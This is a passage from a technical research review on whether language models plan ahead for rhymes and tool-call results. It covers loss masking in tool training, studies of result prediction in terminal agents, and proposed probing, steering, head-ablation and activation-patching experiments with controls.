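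Models trained with teacher forcing can still learn to plan, as they do for articles and sometimes for rhymes. Planning may be easier to learn in those cases. A model that guesses the coming noun correctly even some of the time immediately gets better at predicting "a" or "an", whereas in the path-finding task a partly correct method gains nothing.

### Which tokens count in tool training

Pretraining text sometimes shows code or commands with their output, as in programming tutorials and terminal logs. Silva and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction encourages models to learn what programs do, and that later training on execution traces and test results adds to this. Their probes don't show how much each kind of training contributes.

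When a command's result appears in pretraining text, the loss on that result can also improve what the model computes while processing the command. It does much less to train the model to represent the result before the command, because the command is already in the context when the model predicts the result.

After pretraining, models usually learn tool use in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example transcripts. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training makes the tokens from successful attempts more likely. Both stages commonly use a loss mask, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss but keeps them in the text the model reads.

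In a simplified transcript of five tokens, a model calls a weather tool for Tokyo, receives "18 degrees" and answers "mild". The table shows which tokens count toward the loss.

| Token | Role | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning, results masked | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `weather` | Call | Yes | Yes | Yes, weighted by reward |
| `Tokyo` | Argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, weighted by reward |
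| `18` | Result | Yes | No | No |
| `degrees` | Result | Yes | No | No |
| `mild` | Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, weighted by reward |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, treats masking tool results as a firm rule. It warns that a model trained to predict results will learn to invent them instead of calling the tool. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) also masks retrieved text, so that training concentrates on the model's own behavior.

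The model would predict `18` from the position of `Tokyo`. When masking removes the loss on that prediction, training shapes the state at `Tokyo` only through how much it helps the model predict "mild" later. By then the model can read the real result, so guessing the temperature at `Tokyo` would not help.

A guess the model makes before the call can still help in supervised fine-tuning if it makes the call in the training example easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, it can help if it leads to a call that earns a higher reward, much as lookahead helped the Sokoban agent.

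### Reward without better prediction

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested whether models trained by reward alone get better at predicting results. The researchers used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, to train Qwen3 models to complete tasks in a computer terminal. The model attempts each task 16 times, and training makes the tokens from above-average attempts more probable. All the tokens a model writes in an attempt share one score, so a pointless command in a successful attempt gets the same credit as a useful one.

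GRPO made Qwen3-8B better at choosing commands, raising its success rate on held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. It hardly changed how well the model predicted terminal output, which the researchers measured on 2,168 transcripts produced by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

This counts against the idea that reward alone soon improves a model's general ability to predict results, but it doesn't rule out lookahead. The model may have learned to use expectations it already had, or to anticipate only whether a command would help. And as with Qwen-AgentWorld, the model predicts the output only after reading the command.

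ECHO adds a second loss for predicting terminal output, weighted at 0.05. For Qwen3-8B, this prediction loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training. On two less familiar sets, it fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. Success on the held-out tasks rose to 63.7%, compared with 54.9% for GRPO alone.

With the extra loss, Qwen3-8B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder public benchmark, rose from 2.70% to 5.17%, or from 12 successes to 23 in 445 attempts (89 tasks, five attempts each). Qwen3-14B rose from 23 successes to 48. A version of Qwen3-8B first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations rose only from 34 to 35, so the extra loss may help partly by making the model familiar with terminals, which the demonstrations also do.

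In another experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues took their best 8B model, switched off the reward, and trained it to predict only the output of its commands, not the commands themselves. The table gives the best change in success rate they found on each set of tasks. For all but the first set, they trained only on attempts in which every tool call was valid.

| Tasks | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
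|---|---|
| Held-out tasks like those in training | +3.8 |
| Python scripts | +10.0 |
| Unfamiliar terminal tasks | +5.2 |
| Harder terminal tasks | −3.9 |

The three gains show that learning to predict results can change which commands a model writes, even when training does not reward the commands. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from the best point in each run. The experiment doesn't show how the change happened. The model may have started to compare expected results, or it may have become more familiar with the files and errors in such tasks.

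Weighting prediction more heavily can also make an agent worse. At a weight of 0.2, in some runs the agent collapsed into making attempts whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful.

### Learning actions and results together

Supervised fine-tuning on actions alone can make a model worse at predicting the results of those actions. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal transcripts, in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. When the loss excluded this output, the models became worse at predicting it than before fine-tuning, even though it was still in their input. When the loss included the output, prediction improved, including on error messages and other text that varies between tasks.

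The researchers also compared the gradient from the action tokens with the gradient from the output tokens. At the start of fine-tuning, the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, the similarity fell to about zero. From then on, learning to imitate actions did almost nothing to help the model predict output.

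This is only weak evidence that models choose actions and predict results with separate machinery. The early similarity may come from learning the layout of the transcripts, which helps with both tasks. Later, the gradients reflect the weight changes that would still reduce each loss, and two tasks can need unrelated changes even if they use many of the same heads and features.

All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, with no loss on the output. The table shows their success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 afterward, first for a single attempt and then for at least one success in 16 attempts.

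| Model | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Actions only | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Actions and output together | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Output first, then actions | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions only | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions and output together | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Output first, then actions | 11.9% | 23.6% |

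Training on both together improved the 4B model's success on single attempts, while the 8B model succeeded less often on a single attempt but more often over many. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains over many attempts to the greater variety these models retained after reinforcement learning in the later parts of commands, such as file paths and settings. Sampling more randomly from the actions-only model didn't close the gap, so the useful variety came from what the models had learned. But a model could learn this variety without choosing commands by their expected output.

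Models that learned the output first and the actions afterward gained little or nothing. Later training on actions alone may have weakened what they had learned about output, as it did in models that started from ordinary pretraining. The warning that training on unmasked tool output will make models invent it also looks too strong for this setting, since models trained on both actions and output did about as well as the others immediately after fine-tuning. The terminal software supplies the output, so the agent never has to write it.

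Zhang and colleagues cite several other 2026 methods that train agents on what the environment returns. One of them, RWML, rewards a model when its predicted next state matches the actual one.

### Training on execution traces

*CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, extends result prediction. It describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on records of running programs. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model learned from more than 120 million traced Python functions. Each trace gives the values of the local variables before a line runs, the line itself, and the values afterward.

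The team also used 3 million transcripts of agents fixing bugs and adding missing code. The loss covered the agents' actions and a random half of the environment's replies. The team left out the other half because the replies were not very varied. It kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, since both show how an environment responds.

In most of this training, the model reads an action and then predicts its effect, as in the terminal studies. One of the team's demonstrations reverses the order, so the desired behavior can guide the code. The model receives only a description of a function or conditions its output must meet. It writes an execution trace that satisfies them, with variable values and lines of code, and then assembles the function from those lines.

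This is explicit planning, so it doesn't show that CWM represents the result internally when it writes code normally. The terminal studies don't show this either, because they measured predicted text and task success.

### What survives fine-tuning

If a model learns to look ahead when writing verse during pretraining, later training on tool use could connect the same mechanism to tool calls, build a separate one, or damage the original. The most detailed evidence on how fine-tuning affects a circuit comes from a task that doesn't involve lookahead.

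Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B remembers which object is in which box. The model reads sentences such as "The apple is in box F" for seven boxes and then has to complete "Box F contains the". The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups:

1. One group collects information where the box's label first appears.
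2. A second group brings that information to the label in the question.
3. A third group carries it to the last token.
4. The fourth group uses it to find the object and copy it into the answer.

The information passed along is mainly the object's position in the text, not its name. Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. They replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their average outputs and left the MLP blocks unchanged. The table compares each full model's accuracy with its accuracy using only those 72 heads.

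| Model | Further training | Full model | Original 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small additions to the weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored 1% or less, so the original circuit remained after fine-tuning. Each group of heads also kept its role. Copying the circuit's activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B improved Llama-7B's answers, which shows that the models still represent the information in compatible ways.

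Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves the existing mechanism rather than replacing it. By their figures, it also adds to the circuit. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of those points. When they searched for the circuit again in the two models trained on arithmetic, they found about 175 heads, including most of the original ones.

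Lookahead circuits may persist through fine-tuning in the same way. Steering at the line break works in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Both versions of Gemma 2 2B also had candidate planning features for Python. Some base models represent the right tool before they have learned to write its name, which suggests that fine-tuning can connect existing information to a new output.

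A circuit can survive fine-tuning without being reused for a new task, since a model could keep its rhyme heads through tool training and still choose its tool calls with different heads. Prakash and colleagues tested only the same task before and after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' finding that output prediction declined also shows that fine-tuning can weaken an ability related to the training data, so the survival of one mechanism is limited evidence about the others.

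A more direct comparison would track a rhyme circuit through tool training and check whether its attention heads begin to affect which calls the model makes. No one seems to have published such a comparison. Meta has released CWM checkpoints from after training on traces, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, so the comparison would be possible if CWM turns out to plan its rhymes.

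## Test tasks in which the target is a result, not a word

Following a rhyme circuit through tool training could show that its attention heads affect which call a model writes, but not that the model chooses the call for its result, because calls and results are correlated in ordinary tool use. To separate them, researchers need tasks in which the same call can return different results and different calls can return the same result. The tasks below are proposals, although several of their controls come from published experiments.

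### One goal, four ways to reach it

Suppose a model must always produce a word that rhymes with "grab it", and the word is "rabbit". It could do this in four ways.

| Task | What the model writes | Where "rabbit" appears |
|---|---|---|
| Verse | "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" | In the model's own text |
| Printing | `print("rabbit")` | In the model's code and the output |
| Lookup | `lookup("K3")` | In a table in the prompt and the result |
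| Reversal | `print("tibbar"[::-1])` | Only in the output |

In Python, `[::-1]` reverses a string. The target stays the same here, unlike in the earlier circuit comparisons. Researchers can also match the distance to the target by requiring a fixed comment before the code.

The printing task tests whether switching from verse to code is enough to change the mechanism. The model still writes "rabbit" itself, so it could plan the word as it plans a rhyme, without anticipating any output. If the parts of the model that carry the rhyme in verse play no role in either the printing task or the lookup task, the switch to code could explain both findings, so the lookup task would provide little evidence about how the model plans for results.

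Reversal keeps the word "rabbit" out of both the prompt and the code, but the code still contains "tibbar", which reveals the result. Spelling a word backward is also hard for a model that reads text in chunks of several letters. Joining "rab" and "bit" would be easier.

### The swapped table

The lookup task separates the call from the result more cleanly. The model is told in the prompt that `lookup` returns the word stored under a key. In table A, K3 holds "rabbit" and K7 holds "violin", and in table B the two words are swapped. One goal is to find a word that rhymes with "grab it", and the other is to find one that rhymes with "begin".

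| Goal | Result | Correct key, table A | Correct key, table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes with "grab it" | "rabbit" | K3 | K7 |
| Rhymes with "begin" | "violin" | K7 | K3 |

Each key occurs once with each result. Researchers could record the model's activations just before it starts the call and look for a direction that splits these four cases into two pairs. The direction tracks the result if it separates the "rabbit" cases from the "violin" cases, since each pair then includes both keys, and it tracks the call if it separates K3 from K7.

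A little arithmetic shows that the key alone does not predict the result. Let s be +1 if the result is "rabbit" and −1 if it is "violin". Let t be +1 for table A and −1 for table B, and let k be +1 for K3 and −1 for K7. Then:

k = s × t

Because s² is always 1, k × s equals t, and t averages zero over the four cases. Someone who knew only that the model would call K3 could therefore guess the result no better than chance, or half the time. With table A alone, they would always be right.

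The key and the table together determine the result. A more powerful probe could multiply the two, but a linear probe can't, so researchers should use linear probes here. They would also need many pairs of words, with some held out for testing, to stop a probe from memorizing the prompts.

Neuroscientists use the same logic. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025) taught 59 people which button to press for each of eight shapes. Each shape had a different combination of correct button (left or right), picture that followed (a house or a face) and reward (10 or 100), so the button did not predict the picture. Before the picture appeared, brain scans contained information about it in a region at the left front of the brain. The strength of this signal in part of the region predicted how well people adjusted when one picture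 lost its value, though the researchers call this finding preliminary.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) report the closest control in language models in *Legible Failures*. In each prompt, they randomly paired eight nouns with eight action words, then asked the model for the action word paired with one of the nouns. In one test, they kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. A probe that only detected which words were present would be right one time in eight. The actual probes beat that rate in 15 of 16 models, by an average of 37 percentage points.

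However, those models had to write the action word themselves, whereas in the lookup task the model writes only the key. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore show that a probe can identify which listed word a question calls for, but not that a model anticipates a result. The probes also found the right word more often than chance on questions the models got wrong, so researchers using the swapped table should analyze correct and incorrect calls separately.

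### Results that are not in the prompt

Both words appear in both tables, so a feature that responds only to their presence would be equally active in all four cases. But the goal may make the model attend more to "rabbit", and the "rabbit" feature could become more active just because the model is reading that word. Nainani and colleagues label this kind of overlap with the prompt "can't say".

The goal also predicts the result perfectly, so a probe that detected the phrase "grab it" would separate the "rabbit" cases from the "violin" cases without any information about the tool. Even if the model represents "rabbit", it may be representing the word that would meet the goal rather than predicting what the tool will return.

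A task in which the model has to compute the results would solve both problems. For example, each key could hold a subtraction whose answer the tool returns, with the goal of getting either the larger or the smaller answer.

| Entries in the table | Result if the goal is "larger" | Result if the goal is "smaller" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 − 7 and 6 − 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 − 4 and 9 − 6 | 3 | 2 |

The number 2 never appears in the prompt. It is the larger answer with one pair of entries and the smaller answer with the other, so neither the goal nor the pair alone predicts whether the tool will return it. The two goals, the two pairs, and the two ways to assign each pair's entries to K3 and K7 give eight cases. The tool returns 2 in four of them, twice with each key.

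The entry 6 − 4 is present in all eight cases, so a model that works out every answer as it reads will have computed 2 each time. Only the cases in which the model is about to request that answer should differ from the rest. The model also can't find the larger answer just by comparing first numbers, because the entry with the larger answer has the smaller first number in one pair and the larger first number in the other.

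It makes sense to start with tasks whose answers are small numbers. Hanna and Ameisen found planning features more often when the answer was between 1 and 3 in the "is" or "are" sentences, which also have a computed target. However, the model wrote the number itself in those sentences, whereas the tool returns it in these tasks.

A negative finding would be hard to interpret. A model could choose the call by comparing the two answers, then retain only which row to use and no longer represent 2 when it writes the call.

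### Finding a key without planning

A model may solve the original lookup task simply by finding "rabbit" in the table and copying the key next to it. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models do this with prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They found three mechanisms in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters:

- The positional mechanism finds which clause mentions pie and retrieves the name from that clause.
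- The lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" itself to retrieve its partner.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "Ann" that the model has already retrieved.

To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers paired prompts so that patching activations from one prompt into the other would give a different answer under each mechanism. When the list had 20 clauses, the positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the behavior in the middle. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms closely matched the language models' predictions.

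None of this requires lookahead, because everything the model retrieves is already in the text. A two-row table is even easier to handle without lookahead, since simple positional retrieval works well on short lists. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also reports that models find stated facts by their order of mention.

The row order therefore needs to vary too. If K3 always comes first, a direction that seems to track K3 may only track the first row. Listing K7 first in half the prompts separates the key from its position. The order within a row also matters, because in "K3: rabbit" the model processes K3 before it reads "rabbit", so it can't store the word there for later retrieval. Writing "rabbit: K3" lets it combine the two at the key.

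Retrieval alone is not enough when the answers must be computed, because the table contains no 2 for the model to find. The model may still retrieve the key, but it has to work out the answers first and use them to decide which key to retrieve.

### A choice that comes before the key

If the model writes the key immediately after choosing it, the choice may be improvised. A test of backward planning requires a key that affects something the model writes several tokens earlier, much as "accountant" affects the choice of "a" or "an" before it.

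Suppose K3 is in an east archive and K7 is in a west archive, and the model has to open the correct archive before looking up the key. It writes `open("east")`, then a fixed ten-word comment, then `lookup("K3")`. To choose "east" correctly, it needs information about the key, which it doesn't write until after the comment.

Researchers can also swap the archives, so that "east" appears equally often with each key and each result. Two goals, two tables, two row orders and two archive assignments give 16 prompts for each pair of words. Across these prompts, a direction that tracks the result can't simply be tracking the archive's name.

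The model could still compute the key to choose the archive, discard the key, and recompute it after the comment. The larger Qwen-3 models do something similar in couplets when, near the end of the line, they look back for the rhyme. Measuring activations after "east" would show whether information about the key or result persists, and interventions could test whether the model uses that information.

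### Code to run and code to display

A program's result can change without any change to its text if the rules of the language change. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether models can follow such a change. They gave 11 frontier models programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for running them. In the KeywordSwap version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols, so `x + y` subtracts y from x.

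Some models predicted the final values of the variables with up to 90% accuracy under the normal rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with altered rules and more complex programs. Researchers would therefore need to check that a model can follow an unusual rule before looking for a representation of its result, because the model may otherwise predict the usual result.

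*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) applies similar swaps to the question of whether a program can run or contains an error. This kind of result would be a useful target for a later test because it doesn't have to correspond to any word in the output.

Researchers could also keep the code and its rules the same and change what happens to the code. Suppose a function called `show` reverses a word and prints it, so running `show("rats")` prints "star". The model has to make a particular word appear on a screen. In half the prompts, the researchers tell the model that a computer will run the code and display the output, and in the other half that the computer will display the code itself without running it.

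| Word needed on the screen | Code that will run | Code that the screen will only display |
|---|---|---|
| "star" | `show("rats")` | `show("star")` |
| "rats" | `show("star")` | `show("rats")` |

As in the swapped table, each piece of code is paired once with each word on the screen. This task also separates what will happen from what the code means. `show("rats")` means the same thing whether or not it runs, so a model that represents only the code's meaning would represent "star" in both cases. A model that anticipates what will appear on the screen should represent "star" if the code will run and "rats" if it won't.

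The prompt names the word that must appear on the screen, so the goal again predicts the result. Computed answers would remove this problem. For example, one line of code could calculate 6 − 4 and another 9 − 6, and the goal could be to display either the larger or the smaller number.

### Tools that contradict their descriptions

The lookup table lists what each key returns, so a model could choose the right key by following the table without considering what the tool does. To test this, researchers could give the model evidence that the table is wrong.

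Suppose the table lists its keys in pairs. K1 holds "lamp" and K5 holds "spoon", while K3 holds "rabbit" and K7 holds "violin". According to the description, `lookup` still returns the word stored under the key. But in the transcript, K1 returned "spoon" and K5 returned "lamp", so the tool seems to swap the words in each pair. To get "rabbit", a model should therefore call K7, even though the table lists it under K3.

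In a comparison condition, K1 returns "lamp" and K5 returns "spoon", as described. The table, the goal and the description are identical in both conditions, and neither transcript shows a result for K3 or K7. If the model switches from K3 to K7 between conditions, it must have used the earlier results to predict what those keys would return. Copying the key beside "rabbit" would give the wrong answer.

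Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, created the nearest published tasks. In one, they hid the names of functions and removed their documentation. In another, models played chess by choosing among tools with identical interfaces. The tools differed in playing strength or in the stage of the game they suited, and the models had to learn these undocumented differences from experience.

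These tasks mostly withhold information about a tool, whereas the proposed test contradicts the information given. Hallinan and colleagues also measured performance rather than activations. In their method, a language model rewrites the tools' descriptions after seeing how the tools behave. This improved results, but it turns what the model has learned into text, so the agent no longer needs a hidden expectation.

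Models may have trouble ignoring a misleading tool description. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often. *Toolcompass* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning with GRPO, representations of tool calls clustered mainly by application, even when tools in different applications did the same job. If the two conditions used tools from different applications, a probe might detect the application instead of the expected result. This is another reason to use the same tool in both conditions.

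Research on rats suggests how to score the test. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, Fresno, Parkes and colleagues (2019) trained rats to press two levers, each for a different food, and later swapped the foods. They then let the rats eat one food until they had had enough of it, and tested which lever the rats chose when neither delivered food. Rats that had learned the new pairing preferred the lever for the other food. Rats in which the researchers had disconnected two brain regions showed this preference before the swap but not after it.

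The rats received no food during the test, so they could not learn the right choice by trial and error. Tests of tool calls should likewise score only the model's first call to K3 or K7, before it sees the result. The choice alone would not prove that the model represents "rabbit" as the expected result, since it could learn a rule such as "use the other key". Researchers would need to combine this test with computed answers to tell whether the model was using such a rule or an expected result.

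### What each hypothesis predicts

Before comparing mechanisms, researchers need to establish that a model looks ahead to results at all. The table lists what they should find in the activations just before the call or, in the `show` task, just before the string.

| Test | Lookahead to the result | Lookahead only to the call |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped table | Activations track the word, whichever key returns it | Activations track the key, which predicts the word at chance |
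| Computed answers | Activations show whether the result will be 2 | Activations show the key but not the answer |
| Run or display | Activations track what the screen will show | Activations track the string in the code |
| Contradicted description | Activations track the result that earlier calls suggest | Activations track the key, with no separate signal for its result |

Of these tests, those with computed answers would give the clearest evidence, because the goal does not reveal the result. A model that passed only the original swapped-table test might merely represent the target word.

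The predictions in this table are the same whether the model has one general lookahead mechanism or several separate ones, since either could produce lookahead to results. The two hypotheses differ in whether the parts of the model that shape a line of verse toward its rhyme also shape a tool call toward its result.

If sharing is partial, verse and printing might share the parts that prepare for a word the model will write, while lookup and reversal share others that work out what a tool or program will return. The printing task would be especially useful for testing this, because it resembles verse in its target and tool use in its format.

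## Interventions that would show shared machinery

The tasks above can show that a model looks ahead to a tool's result. To show that it uses the same machinery for this as for verse, researchers have to transfer something between the two tasks, such as a probe, a steering direction, a set of attention heads or the effect of training. No published study appears to have done this for verse and tool calls, so the five experiments below are proposals, ordered from the weakest evidence of reuse to the strongest.

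### Reading tool results with a verse probe

Suppose researchers record a model's activations at the line break in many couplets and train a linear probe to predict whether the next line will end in an "-ight" or an "-ain" rhyme. They then apply the probe, without retraining it, to a swapped-table task whose keys return "night" and "rain", reading the activations at the line break before the call.

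If the two tasks share a representation of the target, the probe should score prompts that lead to "night" above prompts that lead to "rain", whichever key returns the word. Couplets and tool prompts produce very different activations, so researchers should first subtract each task's average activation. They should also measure AUC, which doesn't depend on the probe's threshold. A probe trained on the tool prompts would show how much information about the target a probe can find there.

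The main false positive is a word that the model has read but not planned. For example, "night" is in the table, and the goal is to find something that rhymes with it. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three reasons why a probe might find a possible future in a model's activations. The model may encode how its environment works, it may have computed the consequences on the spot, or the probe may have learned to work out the consequences itself. Training the probe only on verse makes the last explanation less likely, because the probe then has no tool prompts to learn from.

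One control is a text encoder, a separate network that turns a prompt into a vector and never makes a tool call. Researchers would train the same kind of probe on the encoder's vectors for couplets and apply it to its vectors for the tool prompts. If that probe transfers as well as the language model's probe, the words in the prompts are enough to explain the result.

A positive result would be more convincing on tasks where the answer must be computed, because the probe couldn't pick it up from the prompt. Researchers could train the probe on couplets that rhyme "blue" with "two" or "sea" with "three", then apply it to tasks where the tool will return 2 or 3 and neither number is in the prompt. The probe might learn the sound of "two" instead of the number, so a failure would be only weak evidence against a shared representation. A success would show that the tasks share a representation,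 but not that the model uses it to choose a call.

### Steering a call with a verse direction

To test for a causal effect, researchers could use line-break activations from couplets to build a direction that changes an "-ight" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme. They would add it at the line break in a tool prompt where the model normally requests the key for "night", and count how often the model requests the key for "rain" instead. The key for "rain" would be K7 in one table and K3 in the swapped table, so a direction that simply favors K7 would fail half the test.

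A raw count is hard to interpret, because any strong push will change some calls and even a direction made for the task won't change them all. A transfer score puts the count on a scale between these two:

T = (V − R) / (O − R)

V is the number of calls that switch to the intended key with the verse direction, R the number with a random direction, and O the number with a direction built from the tool task's own activations. All three directions should have the same length. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that they switch 42, 4 and 60 calls out of 100:

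T = (42 − 4) / (60 − 4) = 38/56 ≈ 0.68

The verse direction scores about two-thirds on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random direction and 1 is the effect of the task's own direction. This score doesn't measure what fraction of the machinery is shared.

With 100 separate trials for each direction, the 95% interval around 0.68 would run from about 0.47 to 0.89. Reusing the same tools and requests makes the true uncertainty larger. In the tool-steering experiments of Wu and colleagues, each target tool appeared in 14 of the 210 pairs, and accounting for this repetition widened the interval on the success rate to about 20 points either side. The score also becomes unreliable when the task's own direction barely works. Counts of 6, 4 and 8 give a score of 0.5 based on two extra calls, so researchers should always report the counts as well.

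The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength and direction. Jacopin found that the best strength varied from 1 to 25 across seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In one of them, swapping the injected feature for another raised the target word's probability from 3.5 times its baseline to 33,860 times, but that was still a probability of only 0.009. Researchers should therefore choose the direction, layer and strength on separate prompts before measuring the effect, and report absolute rates as well as ratios.

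Two controls test for effects that arise only at the output. The first uses a direction that only raises the output score of the intended key. If that direction switched 40 calls in the invented example, its own score would be 36/56, or 0.64, and the verse direction's 0.68 would no longer look impressive. The second compares steering at two positions, because almost any direction has its largest effect just before the token it favors. Researchers should steer at the line break, with a fixed comment between it and the key, and separately at the token just before the key. An effect that appears only at the later position is evidence that steering favored the next token directly rather than changing a plan.

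Neither control removes a more troublesome false positive. Steering toward "-ain" might make the model act as if the user had asked for a rhyme with "rain". The model would then find "rain" in the table and copy the key beside it by ordinary retrieval. The transfer score would be high because both tasks represent the sound in the same way, even if they shared no other machinery.

### Disabling the rhyme heads

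Disabling the five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B that copy the rhyme to the line break would test the route more directly. If the model uses the same heads to prepare a tool call for its result, disabling them should lower its accuracy more on calls that need lookahead than on similar calls that don't.

Ma and Rui replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from another poem, but did not switch the heads off. With the heads off, Gemma-3-27B might still rhyme by taking the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, as most open models do. The experiment therefore has to test verse first. If disabling the heads doesn't affect the rhymes, its effect on tool calls can't show that rhyming and tool calls share machinery.

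Replacing a head's output may work better than setting it to zero, because zero can be a value the rest of the network never normally receives. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task. While the model worked on a second task, the study gave those neurons the values they would have had on an altered version of the second task's input, so the values were natural but carried the wrong information. It then compared how much accuracy fell when the two tasks belonged to the same cognitive domain with how much it fell when they belonged to different domains. Researchers could adapt this procedure to tool calls by giving the rhyme heads the outputs they produce when the same prompt asks for the other result.

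The comparison task needs to match the planning task closely. In the version with two archives, the model has to choose the archive before it writes the key. In the matched task, the prompt includes the archive and key to use, and the model writes the same code. The table shows invented results, measured in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Heads disabled | Call needs lookahead | Prompt states the call |
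|---|---|---|
| Rhyme heads | 30 | 12 |
| Random heads | 5 | 4 |

Removing the rhyme heads lowers the score by 25 points more than removing random heads when the call needs lookahead, and by 8 points more when it doesn't. Only the 17-point difference can be attributed to lookahead. Researchers should add a plain copying task, such as repeating the last word of the previous line, because the five heads copy that word in verse. If removing the heads lowers the score just as much on that task, the model may be reusing a copying mechanism rather than a planning mechanism.

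The main false positives are heads that every task needs. Li and Subramani found that the circuits for all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task. Disabling heads like those two would damage both verse and tool calls, although neither head has anything to do with planning.

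The same study used random control sets drawn from outside the circuit, with the same number of components and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Researchers should likewise test the rhyme heads against many random sets of five heads from the same layers. Merullo and colleagues got a clear result with this kind of control. In their color task, blocking three heads from reading the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among the three colors. Blocking random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

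A specific intervention should also affect the target task much more than unrelated tasks. When Li and Subramani removed the components that were in addition's circuit but not in the comparison circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost an average of 25%. None of their other five tasks showed such a contrast. Disabling individual neurons would not solve the problem, because too few of them recur between examples to define a set of "rhyme neurons".

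MLP blocks are a poor choice for this experiment because they take part in nearly every task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found every MLP block in every circuit it examined, and the parts common to all tasks made up at least half of each circuit.

### Patching in a different planned result

Disabling heads shows that a call depends on them, but not what information they carry. Patching can test whether the model chooses a call because of the result it expects. Researchers would copy activations from one run into a second run, where a different call produces the same result. If the activations carry an expected result, the model should switch to the call that produces that result in the second run.

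The two runs below show how to separate the result from everything else. Each key holds a subtraction, and the tool returns the answer.

| | Run that supplies the activations | Run that receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Entry under K3 | 7 − 5 | 9 − 6 |
| Entry under K7 | 5 − 4 | 8 − 6 |
| Goal | The larger answer | The larger answer |
| Correct call | K3 | K3 |
| Result | 2 | 3 |

Both runs normally call K3. Suppose researchers copy the state at the line break before the call from one run into the other. If that state carries the expected result, 2, the receiving run should switch to K7, because 8 − 6 is 2. If it carries the key, the row, the goal or a shortcut such as choosing the entry with the larger first number, the receiving run should still call K3. Neither prompt contains the number 2, and the two prompts share no digits except those in the keys' names.

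A patch could also switch the call by confusing the model, since there are only two keys. The researchers need a third run whose result is 3, such as one with 7 − 4 under K3 and 5 − 4 under K7. Copying its activations should leave the receiving run on K3, so any switches to K7 measure the damage from patching. In Jacopin's control of this kind for verse, the two poems already rhymed with each other, and the number of correct rhymes fell from 136 to 114 out of 420 after patching, a difference that could be due to chance.

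Jacopin also tested the patching code itself, which is worth doing in any of these experiments. Replacing a state with an identical copy should have no effect, and it had none in all 42 runs. Patching a position where two poems have identical states should also have no effect, but an earlier version of the code failed that check, which exposed a bug. Ma and Rui tried two other replacements, a vector of zeros and a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the other poem's rhyme more than occasionally.

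A failed result patch would be hard to interpret, because by the line break the model may have discarded the answers and kept only the winning row. Researchers could repeat the patch earlier, such as at the end of each row and the end of the goal, before concluding that the model never represented an answer.

A successful patch would be the first direct evidence that a model plans for a tool's result, but it would not show that the model reuses its lookahead on text. To test that, researchers would have to restrict the patch to the rhyme heads. Ma and Rui's two-stage method can do this, using the activations where the answer originates instead of those at the rhyme word. If the call still switches to K7, the heads that carry a rhyme in verse can also carry an expected result. Patching random heads or heads that attend elsewhere should not switch the call.

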